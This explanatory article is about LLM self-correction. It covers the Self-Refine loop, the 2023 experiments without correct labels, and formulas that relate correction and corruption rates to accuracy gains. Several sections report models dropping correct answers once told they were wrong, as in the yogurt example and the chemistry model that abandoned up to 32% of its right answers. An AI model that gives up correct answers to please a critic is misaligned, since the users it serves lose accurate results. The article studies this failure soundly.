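# How mistaken critiques turn correct answers wrong during self-correction, and selection rules that prefer earlier attempts

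## How a model revises its own answer and can lose a correct one

In self-correction, a large language model (a program that writes text in reply to an instruction, called the prompt) answers a question and then revises its answer in response to criticism. The criticism may come from the model itself, another model, a person, or a tool such as a calculator. The idea rests on the hope, expressed in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), that recognising an error should be easier than avoiding it.

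Revision improves answers on some tasks. But correct answers also go through revision, because in ordinary use nobody knows beforehand which answers are correct. A mistaken criticism can then lead the model to replace a right answer with a wrong one. A user who sees only the final version has no sign that an earlier one was better.

### The refinement loop

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, set out the version of the procedure that most later work starts from. One model, M, does everything, under three different prompts. With x for the question, y for an answer and f for a critique, a single pass looks like this:

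- Draft: y₀ = M(x). The model answers the question.
- Critique: f₀ = M(x, y₀). The model reads the question and the draft and comments on the draft. In this role it is the critic.
- Refinement: y₁ = M(x, y₀, f₀). The model writes a new answer from the question, the draft and the critique.

The model then critiques y₁, and the next refinement prompt includes the whole history: y₂ = M(x, y₀, f₀, y₁, f₁). Madaan and colleagues wanted critiques that point to something specific and propose a specific change. In one of their examples, the draft is a program that adds the numbers from 1 to N one at a time. The critique is that this is slow and that the program should use the formula n(n+1)/2, which the refined version does.

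The loop stops when the critique contains a stop signal, such as a score, or when it reaches a fixed limit, which Madaan and colleagues set at four rounds or fewer. It then returns the latest answer. The draft is still in the prompt, but no step compares it with the answer the loop returns. When the loop ends at the round limit, it returns the latest answer even if that answer's own critique lists faults.

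For two of the tasks, the loop chose its final answer differently. When inventing acronyms, the critic scored each attempt out of 25 and the loop returned the one with the highest score. This was sensible because later attempts were sometimes worse. Four successive acronyms for one title scored 11, 17, 12 and 17, and choosing between the two that scored 17 requires a tie-breaking rule. For dialogue replies, the loop also returned the top-scoring attempt but excluded the initial draft, so it returned a revision even when the draft had scored higher than every revision.

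*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) distinguishes two points at which a system can protect the draft. A gate decides from the draft alone whether to revise it. An acceptance rule decides, once the revision is written, whether it replaces the previous answer. The gate uses less compute because it can skip the revision, while the acceptance rule can draw on both answers. The stop signal in Self-Refine works roughly as a gate, and the standard loop has no acceptance rule.

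In 2023, Madaan and colleagues reported that revision improved scores by an average of about 20 percentage points across seven tasks and three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4). When GPT-4 wrote dialogue replies, an automatic judge preferred the refined reply to the draft 74.6% of the time. When the researchers replaced specific critiques with generic ones in a task of reversing a review's sentiment, ChatGPT's score fell from 43.2 to 31.2. Because revision depends this heavily on the critique, a wrong critique can do a lot of damage to the answer.

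Some of the gain came from poor prompts for the first drafts. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a critical survey of the field, found that several of these prompts gave poor instructions, or worked examples that did not fit the task, while the prompts for critique and refinement described the task properly. A model will naturally do better on the revision if only the later prompts explain the task.

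Revision changed scores much less on grade-school maths problems, where an answer is either right or wrong. GPT-3.5 stayed at 64.1%, ChatGPT went from 74.8% to 75.0%, and GPT-4 from 92.9% to 93.1%. Madaan and colleagues attributed this to the critic's inability to tell whether an answer contained an error. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. When the critic rarely reports an error, revision loses few correct answers and fixes few wrong ones. Madaan and colleagues also examined 35 failures in maths and code optimisation. They attributed 33% to critiques that located the error in the wrong place, 61% to critiques that suggested an unsuitable fix, and only 6% to a reviser that misapplied good feedback. The sample is small, but it suggests that most failures come from the critique rather than the revision.

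### Where the criticism comes from

In intrinsic self-correction, the same model critiques and refines its answer with no new information from tools, people or correct labels. Self-Refine is an example. External feedback is information from outside the model, such as the result of running a program's tests, the output of a proof checker, or a retrieved document. Definitions of external feedback vary. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) also counts a critique from a different model as external, although a second model can be just as mistaken as the first.

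*RefineBench* (2025) tests models on 1,000 problems in 11 fields. Most models gained little from five rounds of unaided refinement but improved substantially when the testers supplied feedback. Chen, Wang and Qu surveyed 1,250 papers for *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) and found that almost every new system for refining outputs ties its critique to an external signal, and that papers on purely intrinsic self-correction have become rare.

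An oracle label is the known correct answer to a test question. Some experiments use it to stop revision as soon as the current answer matches the label. When Madaan and colleagues tried this on the maths problems, GPT-3.5, which had gained nothing on its own, rose from 64.1% to 68.9%. In this set-up, the model revises wrong answers that the critic would have let through, but never revises correct ones, so the experiment cannot detect the loss of a correct answer. Labels are not available outside a test, and Huang and colleagues found that the gains disappeared without them.

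### The four outcomes of a revision

Once the draft and the revised answer both have a grade, every question falls into one of four groups: right to right, right to wrong, wrong to right, and wrong to wrong. Zhang counted them for Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, on 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages:

| | Revised answer right | Revised answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Draft right | 2,762 | 159 |
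| Draft wrong | 122 | 227 |

Revision corrected 122 wrong answers but made 159 correct ones wrong. The net loss was 37 answers, or 1.1 percentage points of accuracy, which understates how much revision changed.

A large gain can hide losses in the same way. On 1,319 grade-school maths problems, the smaller Llama-3.1-8B corrected 381 wrong answers and made 44 right ones wrong, for a gain of 25.5 points. Those 44 were nearly a fifth of the answers it had first got right. Only these two kinds of change affect accuracy, and whether revision helps depends on how often each happens and on how many first answers were right.

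### How one correct answer was lost

Huang and colleagues printed a full transcript of GPT-3.5 changing a correct answer to a wrong one. The model had to work out how much Terry spends on yogurt over 30 days if he eats 2 yogurts a day and they are on sale at 4 for $5.00.

The draft's answer was correct. Two yogurts are half a pack of four, so Terry spends 0.5 × $5.00 = $2.50 a day, or 30 × $2.50 = $75 over 30 days.

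The model was then prompted to review its answer and find problems with it. It wrote a critique claiming that the answer contained a mistake. Like the draft, the critique correctly stated that a pack of 4 lasts two days and that this comes to $2.50 a day. The model also correctly calculated that Terry needs 15 packs for 30 days, but it then multiplied 15 by $2.50, the cost of one day's yogurt, instead of $5.00, the price of a pack given in the question. This produced $37.50 instead of the draft's correct answer of $75.

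The last prompt was an instruction to improve the answer based on the problems the model had found. The model apologised for the error, multiplied 15 by $2.50 again, and gave $37.50. The procedure took the latest answer as the final one, so the wrong $37.50 replaced the correct $75.

The loss needed a false alarm from the critic, compliance from the reviser, and a selection rule that discarded the draft. Take away any one of them and the answer is still $75. (A reviser can also spoil a correct answer without a false alarm, by adding a new mistake while it fixes a real but minor flaw. Madaan and colleagues saw refinements introduce new problems in 20% of the dialogue cases they examined.)

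The rate of false alarms depends heavily on the critic. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, solve 100 olympiad maths problems once and gave the same solutions to different critics. Gemini rejected 18 of its own 52 correct solutions, while gpt-oss-20b, a critic from another model family, rejected one. The comparison somewhat favours gpt-oss-20b, because 16% of its reviews were unreadable and counted as approvals, but these are too few to explain the whole gap.

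A critique that wrongly reports a mistake does not always lead the model to change its answer. In another transcript from Huang and colleagues, the draft correctly gives the total number of sheep in three cities as 260. The review begins by apologising for a mistake, but then redoes the sum, reaches 260 again and concludes that there is no problem. Here the model recalculated from the question instead of repeating the critique's arithmetic, as it did in the yogurt problem.

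In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), experimenters isolated compliance by removing the critic and telling a chemistry model that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was. The model abandoned 22–32% of its correct answers and corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones, which suggests that it treated the message as an instruction to change something. The model saw its previous answer without the reasoning behind it, which may have made the answer easier to abandon.

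In some self-correction loops, an observer cannot see a false alarm separately from the model's compliance with it. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) uses a three-step protocol with a written critique for some tasks. For others it uses a two-step protocol, in which the model revisits its answer and writes a new one. Any false alarm in the two-step protocol happens during the revision, so the observer sees only the changed answer.

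Selection is the last step at which a correct draft can be saved. A year before Self-Refine, Saunders and colleagues had their models critique every answer, even a perfect one, so they knew that some refinements would fix problems that did not exist. They therefore compared each refinement with the original, using the model's own estimate of the probability that an answer contains a flaw. When they accepted every refinement without this comparison, small models did exceptionally badly. The comparison helps only if the model's estimates are reliable, though. A model that mistakes $2.50 for the price of a pack may well rate $37.50 above the correct $75.

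Tanveer's counts show how the three failures combine. The model raised a false alarm on 18 of its 52 correct solutions, or 35%. It then returned the same answer in 15 of those cases and changed it to a wrong one in the other three. The pipeline always returned the revision after a rejection, so it lost those three correct answers, about 6% of the 52. Had the model changed its answer after all 18 false alarms, its final accuracy would have dropped below the 52% it scored with no review at all. Tanveer calls this test of one pairing of models on 100 problems a pilot, but it shows that a loop can look safe only because its reviser leaves the answer unchanged after most false alarms.

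## The 2023 experiments on self-correction without correct labels

By 2023, several research groups had reported that language models could correct their own reasoning. One reported gains of about 7% on grade-school maths problems and about 15% on commonsense questions. Huang and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and the University of Illinois, noticed that these groups had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. They repeated the experiments with this stopping rule and then without it. The two models they tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are now several generations old, but researchers were still reanalysing the results in 2026.

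### Questions, models and prompts

The tests used three data sets:

- GSM8K has 1,319 grade-school maths word problems, each with a single number as its answer.
- CommonSenseQA has 1,221 questions about everyday knowledge, each with five options.
- HotpotQA has questions that require several facts to be put together. The model answered 100 of them from memory and scored only if its answer matched the reference exactly.

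GPT-3.5 answered all of these questions. To save money, Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on only 200 random questions from each of the first two sets and 100 from HotpotQA.

The experiments used the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 because an earlier version almost always judged its first answer to be correct. The earlier version would probably have changed almost no answers, whether from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

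The model followed the usual steps of drafting an answer, critiquing it and refining it. The critique prompt was "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer," except on HotpotQA, where the wording came from earlier work. Each round of revision adds two calls to the model after the first draft, so one round takes three calls in total and two rounds take five.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers in each condition.

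| Model and data set | Draft | With labels, up to two rounds | Without labels, one round | Without labels, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

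With labels, every score went up. Without them, every score was lower after two rounds than before any revision.

### Why the labels guaranteed a gain

Because revision stops once an answer matches the correct label, the critic reviews only wrong answers. Accuracy therefore cannot fall, even with a model that would make every correct answer wrong when revising it.

Huang and colleagues showed that such a gain requires little skill by replacing the model's revisions on CommonSenseQA with random guesses. Each question has five options, so after a wrong answer, one of the remaining four is right. Guessing among them without repeats fixes, on average, a quarter of the original errors in each round. GPT-3.5 began with 24.2% of its answers wrong, so each round adds about 6 percentage points. Accuracy rises to 81.9% after one round, 87.9% after two and 100% after four.

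With correct labels, two rounds of self-correction took GPT-3.5 to 89.7%, barely better than guessing. GPT-4 reached 85.5%, below the 91.0% it would have reached by guessing. These results are therefore not evidence that either model could recognise its mistakes. Huang and colleagues accept the use of labels when something in the real task can replace them, as unit tests can for a program. But someone who already has the answer to a maths problem has little reason to ask a model for it.

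### What happened without labels

The largest loss was on CommonSenseQA, where one round of revision cut GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 38.1%. GPT-3.5 had about 925 correct answers before revision and about 460 fewer after it, so it must have changed at least 460 correct answers, nearly half, to wrong ones.

Huang and colleagues attribute this to the wrong options, which often seem relevant to the question. In one transcript, the model is asked what a fencing thrust with a sharp sword towards a person would result in, and it correctly chooses "puncture wound". When told to find problems, it reasons that fencers normally use blunted swords, even though the question specifies a sharp one, and switches to "competition". With five plausible options, a model that has to find a problem can nearly always make some case for a different answer.

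Maths answers changed less. Over two rounds, GPT-3.5 kept its original answer on 74.7% of the GSM8K problems and changed it on the other 334 or so. More answers went from right to wrong than from wrong to right, but the net loss was only about 16 problems.

The HotpotQA results are weaker evidence. The set had only 100 questions, so GPT-3.5's fall from 26% to 25% is a difference of one correct answer. Huang and colleagues left this set out of their analysis of changed answers because it was so small.

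### How many correct answers GPT-4 lost

That analysis covered only GPT-3.5. For GPT-4 there are only totals, from which Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, worked out a range for how many correct answers it turned wrong. On GSM8K, GPT-4 had 191 of 200 answers right before revision and 183 after one round, so it turned 8 more answers wrong than it corrected. Only 9 answers were wrong before revision, so it corrected between 0 and 9 and turned between 8 and 17 correct answers wrong, or 4% to 9% of the 191.

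The published totals cannot narrow this range. If GPT-4 turned eight correct answers wrong and corrected none, the best possible acceptance rule would only have restored the original score of 191. If it turned 17 correct answers wrong and corrected all nine wrong ones, a rule that always picked the better of the two answers would have scored 200 out of 200.

The labelled run is easier to interpret because GPT-4 could not lose a correct answer. It went from 191 correct answers to 195, so Reitich concludes that it made exactly four corrections. If it had also made four corrections in the first unlabelled round, it would have lost 12 correct answers there. But the labelled run allowed two rounds, so the same number may not apply.

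After the second unlabelled round, GPT-4 had 178 answers right, 13 fewer than in its draft. By the same arithmetic, between 13 and 22 of the originally correct answers ended up wrong.

Two hundred questions is a small sample, and whether a fall of eight could be luck depends on the missing counts of gains and losses. If revision made no real difference to accuracy, each change would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss. A split at least as uneven as eight losses to no gains would then occur less than 1% of the time, but one at least as uneven as 17 losses to nine gains would occur about 17% of the time. The fall after two rounds is harder to attribute to luck, because the most even split the totals allow is 22 losses to nine gains, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 3% of the time.

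### Whether the model or the prompt was at fault

Huang and colleagues attributed the losses to the instruction to review, which adds no new information about the question but does add text that can pull the model towards a different answer. They argued that if a model is well trained and its prompt is well written, its draft should already be about the best answer it can give. They also suggested that models can tell when a reply is inappropriate but struggle to spot errors in their own reasoning.

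Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues provided evidence for the second part of this explanation in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, which tested finding mistakes separately from fixing them. The models they tested generally struggled to find logical mistakes, but could correct a mistake once they knew where it was. A model that is told to report mistakes but cannot find its own will have to report some that do not exist.

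Huang and colleagues also tested critique prompts other than "Find problems with your answer", which presupposes that there are problems and so might lead a model to change correct answers. Accuracy on GSM8K fell with all of them, by differing amounts. The researchers accepted that some prompt might help on a particular benchmark, but argued that this would no longer be intrinsic self-correction, because finding the prompt would use feedback from people or from example questions. The same effort could also go into improving the first prompt, which would avoid the extra model calls.

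Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, pursued the objection anyway. They compared the "find problems" prompt with two others. One told the model to check whether its answer was correct or incorrect and act accordingly. The other, a neutral prompt, told the model to verify whether the response was the most appropriate answer and then answer the original question again. They also set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word, to zero, whereas Huang and colleagues had used the default of 1.

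These are the average scores across six data sets:

| Model | Draft | "Find problems" | "Correct or incorrect" | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74.8 | 69.1 | 73.5 | 75.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.1 | 80.5 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.8 | 62.1 | 71.8 | 74.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 55.2 | 56.0 | 55.8 | 56.1 |

For three of the four models, the "find problems" prompt lowered accuracy substantially, while the neutral prompt didn't lower it at all. On GSM8K, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell from 94.5% to 89.5% with the "find problems" prompt and rose to 95% with the neutral one. Much of the accuracy loss in the 2023 experiments therefore probably came from the wording of the prompts.

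Liu and colleagues offer a simple account of why. Suppose that a loaded prompt makes a model change some extra answers more or less at random. If 95 out of 100 drafts are correct, nearly all of those extra changes will hit correct answers, and there are only five wrong ones that could benefit. (The next section gives the general formula.)

Higher temperatures seem to have made self-correction worse for GPT-3.5. Liu and colleagues noticed that it tended to give a verdict on its answer before justifying it, so a verdict that was wrong by chance would shape the rest of the response. GPT-4 reasoned first, and its results did not get worse as the temperature rose. This may partly explain why asking GPT-3.5 to "find problems" lowered its CommonSenseQA score by less than 10 points at temperature zero, compared with nearly 38 in the earlier test, although the two tests also used different versions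 of the model.

However, the neutral prompt's average gains were only 0.6 to 1.1 points, for three times as many calls, so it did not make these models good critics. Liu and colleagues found larger gains with Qwen 2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. The 14-billion-parameter version improved from 74.5% to 88.6% on GSM8K. But its drafts had scored more than ten points below those of the 3-billion-parameter version, which suggests that the drafts had a problem almost any second attempt would have fixed.

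These experiments strongly support half of the 2023 explanation, that the models had little ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones, since even a fair prompt helped them very little. But the losses were not inevitable, because they happened when models that judged their answers poorly were also told to object to them.

### Comparisons with voting and with better first prompts

Even where revision raises accuracy, the gain may come from the extra calls to the model, since any method that makes five calls might do better than a single call. A natural baseline is self-consistency, in which a model answers the same question several times independently and the most common answer is chosen.

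Huang and colleagues compared multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model criticise one another's answers, with a vote over the same number of responses. Debate did no better. Like voting, debate generates several answers and selects one, so it can benefit from selection even if the criticism contributes nothing. Huang and colleagues argued that claims about self-correction should exclude this effect.

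Another advantage of voting is that it involves no critic, so no mistaken critique can lead the model to abandon a correct answer. A vote can still discard a correct draft, but only if the model gives the same wrong answer more often than the correct one.

The other simple explanation for the gains is a poor first prompt. The previous section described this problem in Self-Refine, and Huang and colleagues tested it on one of that paper's tasks. The model had to write text using all of 20 to 30 given words. The original first prompt did not clearly say that every word had to appear, but the critique prompt had the model look for missing ones, so revision improved the score.

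Huang and colleagues added one sentence to the first prompt, telling the model to include all of the words. The new drafts covered many more of the words than Self-Refine's revised answers had. Applying the Self-Refine critique and revision to these better drafts lowered coverage. So the same revision step helped weak drafts and harmed strong ones, even though finding errors in this task only requires checking a list.

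### When self-correction works, according to the 2024 survey

Kamoi and colleagues reviewed the field up to May 2024 and applied these criticisms more widely. They argued that an experiment that uses correct answers during revision is unrealistic and cannot settle any question about self-correction. They also argued that an experiment that starts from weak drafts is an unfair test of whether a model can improve its own best work, although it can still show whether the final answers are better than another method's.

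By this standard, they found no study in which a prompted model had successfully corrected itself on general tasks using only its own critiques. They did find conditions under which self-correction worked:

- **Reliable external feedback.** Running a program, for example, reveals errors that the model missed. A fair test has to let the model use outside help for its draft too, where it can. Several studies gave a model a search engine only for the revision, when searching would also have improved the draft. A code interpreter raises less of a problem, because there is no easy way to use one before there is some code to run.
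- **Large-scale training in critique.** Models improved when researchers trained them on examples of good critiques and revisions, but many of these projects used more than 100,000 examples. Nobody had shown that a small number would do.
- **Answers that are much easier to check than to produce.** If a model has to name politicians born in New York, it can check each name with a separate, simpler question. In a puzzle that requires making 24 from four given numbers, it only has to work out whether the result is 24.

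Most reasoning problems do not meet the last condition, since checking a chain of reasoning can be as hard as producing one. Kamoi and colleagues concluded that the critique is the bottleneck, because models can refine an answer well when they receive reliable feedback but have trouble generating that feedback themselves. This agrees with what Tyen and colleagues found. The word-inclusion task suggests a further condition, which is that the draft must contain enough errors for easy checking to be useful. Kamoi and colleagues count this task among those that suit self-correction, because anyone can see whether a word is missing, yet revision made the strong drafts worse.

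In their survey, Kamoi and colleagues also wrote that researchers should test self-correction with strong prompts before reporting that it fails. They noted that most studies of intrinsic self-correction, including the one by Huang and colleagues, used simple prompts. The results from Liu and colleagues show that this criticism was fair for the size of the losses, but not for the lack of gains.

All of this evidence predates models that learn to check their own reasoning through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. Kamoi and colleagues mention the first prominent one, OpenAI's o1, only in a later addition to the survey. Newer models give mixed results. Stav and colleagues found in 2026 that self-correction raised overall accuracy on every benchmark they used, but on two of them it changed as many as 13.25% of all answers from right to wrong.

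## How correction and corruption rates decide whether revision pays

Liu and colleagues argued that needless changes do the most harm to strong models. Their argument can be stated exactly using the baseline accuracy p0 (the share of drafts that are right), the correction rate c (the share of wrong answers that revision corrects) and the corruption rate γ (the share of right answers that revision makes wrong).

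### From the four outcomes to one equation

In Zhang's counts of the four outcomes for Llama-3.1-70B, 2,921 of 3,270 drafts were right (p0 = 89.3%). Revision corrected 122 of the 349 wrong answers (c = 35.0%) and corrupted 159 of the 2,921 right ones (γ = 5.4%).

As a share of all questions, the gains are (1 − p0)c, because 1 − p0 of the drafts were wrong and revision fixed a fraction c of those. The losses are p0γ. If p1 is the accuracy after revision, then

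p1 − p0 = (1 − p0)c − p0γ

For Llama-3.1-70B, the gains come to 3.73 percentage points and the losses to 4.86, for a net loss of 1.13 points.

Reitich calls this an accounting identity. It holds for any model and any kind of revision, as long as the experimenter grades the same questions by the same rule before and after. A critic that only labels answers right or wrong has no correction or corruption rate, because it produces no new answer to grade. The equation also requires counts of individual changes, so the published totals for GPT-4 in 2023 gave only a range. It describes only the questions that were graded, and using the rates to predict anything else requires assuming that they stay the same.

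### The break-even condition

Revision raises accuracy when (1 − p0)c is larger than p0γ. Dividing both sides by 1 − p0 gives the break-even condition:

c > γ · p0/(1 − p0)

The multiplier p0/(1 − p0) is the number of right drafts for every wrong one. It is 3 at a baseline accuracy of 75% and 19 at 95%. The table shows the effect on 1,000 questions for a hypothetical reviser that corrects 40% of wrong answers and turns 4% of right ones wrong.

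| Baseline accuracy | Multiplier | Correction rate needed | Answers gained | Answers lost | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 4% | 200 | 20 | +180 |
| 75% | 3 | 12% | 100 | 30 | +70 |
| 90% | 9 | 36% | 40 | 36 | +4 |
| 95% | 19 | 76% | 20 | 38 | −18 |

The same reviser raises accuracy by 7 points for a model that starts at 75% and lowers it by 1.8 points for one that starts at 95%. At 95%, a corruption rate above 1/19, or about 5.3%, lowers accuracy even if the reviser fixes every wrong answer.

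Liu and Meng reached the same condition in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*. In their tests of seven models, a corruption rate of about 0.5% separated the models that revision harmed from those it did not. A threshold that low cannot be general, because a model with enough wrong answers to fix can still benefit from revision at a much higher corruption rate.

A gate changes the calculation by keeping some drafts out of revision. *The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) extends the equation to a gate that sends a share h of the wrong drafts and a share f of the right drafts to be revised. The change in accuracy is (1 − p0)hc − p0fγ, with c and γ measured on the drafts sent for revision. Revision raises accuracy if h/f is greater than p0γ/((1 − p0)c), so a gate that selects wrong drafts at a high enough rate relative to right ones can make revision raise accuracy even when revising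 every draft would lower it.

### Two models on GSM8K

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, measured both rates for 11 models on six data sets. Their prompt simply asked the question again. They report c as the "critique score" and 1 − γ as the "confidence level". These are their results for two of the models on GSM8K, with the break-even figures worked out from them:

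| | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline accuracy (p0) | 93.6% | 71.0% |
| Corruption rate (γ) | 3.2% | 8.3% |
| Correction rate (c) | 23.9% | 44.9% |
| Correction rate needed to break even | 46.8% | 20.3% |
| Gains, as a share of all questions | 1.5% | 13.0% |
| Losses, as a share of all questions | 3.0% | 5.9% |
| Accuracy after revision (p1) | 92.1% | 78.1% |

Revision lowered GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy but not Llama3-8B's, even though GPT-4 Turbo was less than half as likely to turn a right answer wrong. GPT-4 Turbo had 14.6 right drafts for every wrong one, compared with 2.4 for Llama3-8B, so it had more right answers at risk for each wrong one it could fix.

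Swapping the two models' baselines reverses both results. A model with GPT-4 Turbo's rates that started at 71.0% would gain 4.7 points, while one with Llama3-8B's rates that started at 93.6% would lose 4.9. These figures are calculated, not measured, and a real model with a different baseline would probably have different rates too. For revision to raise GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy, a gate would have to send its wrong answers to revision at about twice the rate of its right ones, if c and γ stayed the same.

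A high correction rate doesn't guarantee that revision will improve accuracy. On CommonSenseQA, GPT-4 Turbo corrected 52.9% of its wrong answers but turned 18.3% of its right ones wrong, and its accuracy fell from 85.0% to 77.4%. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-72B corrected only 7.5% of its wrong answers, but its accuracy still rose slightly, from 95.7% to 95.9%, because it turned just 0.1% of its right ones wrong.

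Yang and colleagues also devised a single score for comparing models with different baselines. They assumed that a model is at least as likely to be right after seeing a right draft as with no draft, and at most as likely after seeing a wrong one. Under this assumption, accuracy after revision must lie between p0² and 2p0 − p0². The score places a model's accuracy within that range on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 means no change. On GSM8K, GPT-4 Turbo scored 38.1 and Llama3-8B scored 67.3. The score was meant to remove the effect of the baseline, but it does not. With the same correction and corruption rates, GPT-4 Turbo would score about 61 if its baseline were 71.0%.

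### How reliable the measured rates are

Strong models make few mistakes, so their correction rates are estimated from few examples. Yang and colleagues had each closed model answer 500 random GSM8K questions three times. Only about 96 of GPT-4 Turbo's roughly 1,500 drafts were wrong. Even if those errors were independent, its true correction rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 33%.

Yang and colleagues did not need repeated sampling for multiple-choice questions with open models. They read the probability the model gave each option, then presented each option in turn as the model's previous answer and read the probabilities again.

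Papers also use different denominators for these rates. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) reports right-to-wrong changes as a share of all answers, so that share must be divided by p0 to get γ. It also revises many attempts at each question and then takes a vote. The identity still describes the individual answers here, but it doesn't determine the final score, because a few attempts that go wrong may not change the result of the vote.

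A more serious problem is that some apparent corrections have nothing to do with reasoning. A grading program has to find the final answer in the model's text, so it marks a draft wrong if the draft runs out of space before stating its answer. A shorter revision that states the same answer then looks like a correction. Similarly, when a long revision gets cut off, a correct answer can appear to have turned wrong.

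Chen and colleagues checked for this in 29 combinations of model and task, using open models of up to 12 billion parameters. In the 12 combinations where at least 5% of drafts had no readable answer, answers becoming readable or unreadable generally affected accuracy more than changes from one readable answer to another. Rewriting the prompts so that fewer answers were cut off turned apparent losses into apparent gains.

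To test the cause, Chen and colleagues took reasoning the models had already written and forced the models to finish it with a readable answer. In the median case, this removed 71% of the gap between the apparent effect of revision and its effect on answers that were readable both times. The rest of the gap may partly come from models actually changing their answers. A similar problem with unreadable answers could also explain the large gain that Liu and colleagues found for Qwen 2.5 after unusually weak drafts.

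### What happens over many rounds

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, extended the identity to repeated revision. Let p_t be the accuracy after t rounds. The right answers in any round are those that survived from the previous round plus those that revision has just corrected:

p_t = (1 − γ)p_(t−1) + c(1 − p_(t−1))

If c and γ are the same in every round, there is one accuracy at which gains and losses balance. Setting c(1 − p) equal to γp gives

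p* = c/(γ + c)

Subtracting p* from both sides of the previous equation shows that each round multiplies the distance from p* by 1 − γ − c. After t rounds, therefore,

p_t = p* + (1 − γ − c)^t · (p0 − p*)

As long as γ + c is between 0 and 1, the last term shrinks towards zero and accuracy moves steadily towards p*, whatever its starting value. Since p* is also the break-even baseline, revision helps a model that starts below it and hurts one that starts above it. If the first round lowers accuracy, further rounds lower it more.

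The table applies the formula to the two models on GSM8K. The first two columns of figures are measurements, and the rest are projections from a single round.

| Model | Draft | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 5 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6% | 92.1% | 91.1% | 90.3% | 89.3% | 88.2% |
| Llama3-8B | 71.0% | 78.1% | 81.5% | 83.0% | 84.1% | 84.4% |

Yang and colleagues call p* an upper bound, which is true only for a model that starts below it. GPT-4 Turbo starts above p*, so its accuracy falls towards p*, making it a lower bound. Given the uncertainty in GPT-4 Turbo's correction rate alone, its p* could be anywhere between about 83% and 91%.

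At its projected limit, Llama3-8B would still turn 7% of all its answers from right to wrong in every round and another 7% from wrong to right, so its score would remain stable even though individual answers kept changing.

Under the formula, if γ is zero, so that no correct answers are lost, accuracy approaches 100% over many rounds for any correction rate above zero. Yang and colleagues therefore saw little promise in intrinsic self-correction and more in external feedback, which can stop a model from abandoning right answers.

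### Tests of the formula

Yang and colleagues tested their theory on some combinations of eight models and eight data sets. They measured the three numbers in one round, used them to calculate a predicted accuracy curve, and compared it with the model's actual accuracy over five rounds. The two curves were close. With the prompt "Are you sure?", Llama3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K fell towards a limit below its starting point, so the theory can describe losses as well as gains.

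They also set Llama3-8B's starting accuracy to values from 0% to 100% by choosing which drafts to give it. Accuracy always settled at the same level. This was almost inevitable on multiple-choice questions, because the model saw only the last option chosen and so faced the same choice in every round. The test is more informative on open-ended questions, but when the model had produced no wrong answer to a question, the experimenters made one by cutting a correct answer short. An unfinished answer is probably easier to repair than a real mistake.

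Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MarkovScale*, derived the same limit and compared it with the final accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small open reasoning model. The average error over five maths benchmarks was 2.88 percentage points. The error was 0.1 points or less on three of them, so it must have averaged about 7 points on the other two. Two of the five benchmarks have only 30 questions each, so chance may account for some of the error.

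Wang and colleagues also tried to estimate the rates for each question separately, which would let a system revise only the answers likely to improve. These estimates were too unstable, so the researchers used one average pair of rates for each data set.

### Why a single pair of rates can mislead

In the 2025 experiments, each round's prompt contained only the latest answer. Yang and colleagues argued that a given question should therefore have the same correction and corruption rates in every round. They found that the average rates for Llama3-8B also stayed nearly constant. Self-Refine instead puts all earlier answers and critiques in the prompt, so the rates for a question could change between rounds.

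The average correction and corruption rates for a data set can change as revision continues, even when each question's rates are fixed. Revision fixes the easily corrected answers first, so the wrong answers that remain are harder to fix and the average correction rate falls.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the questions are split into two equal groups, both with a corruption rate of 5%. The first group starts at 40% accuracy with a correction rate of 50%, and the second starts at 95% with a correction rate of 5%. One round raises overall accuracy from 67.5% to 79.3%, and extrapolating from that round's average rates gives a limit of about 90%. But accuracy peaks at 84.5% after three rounds and then declines towards 70%, as slow losses in the second group outweigh the gains in the first.

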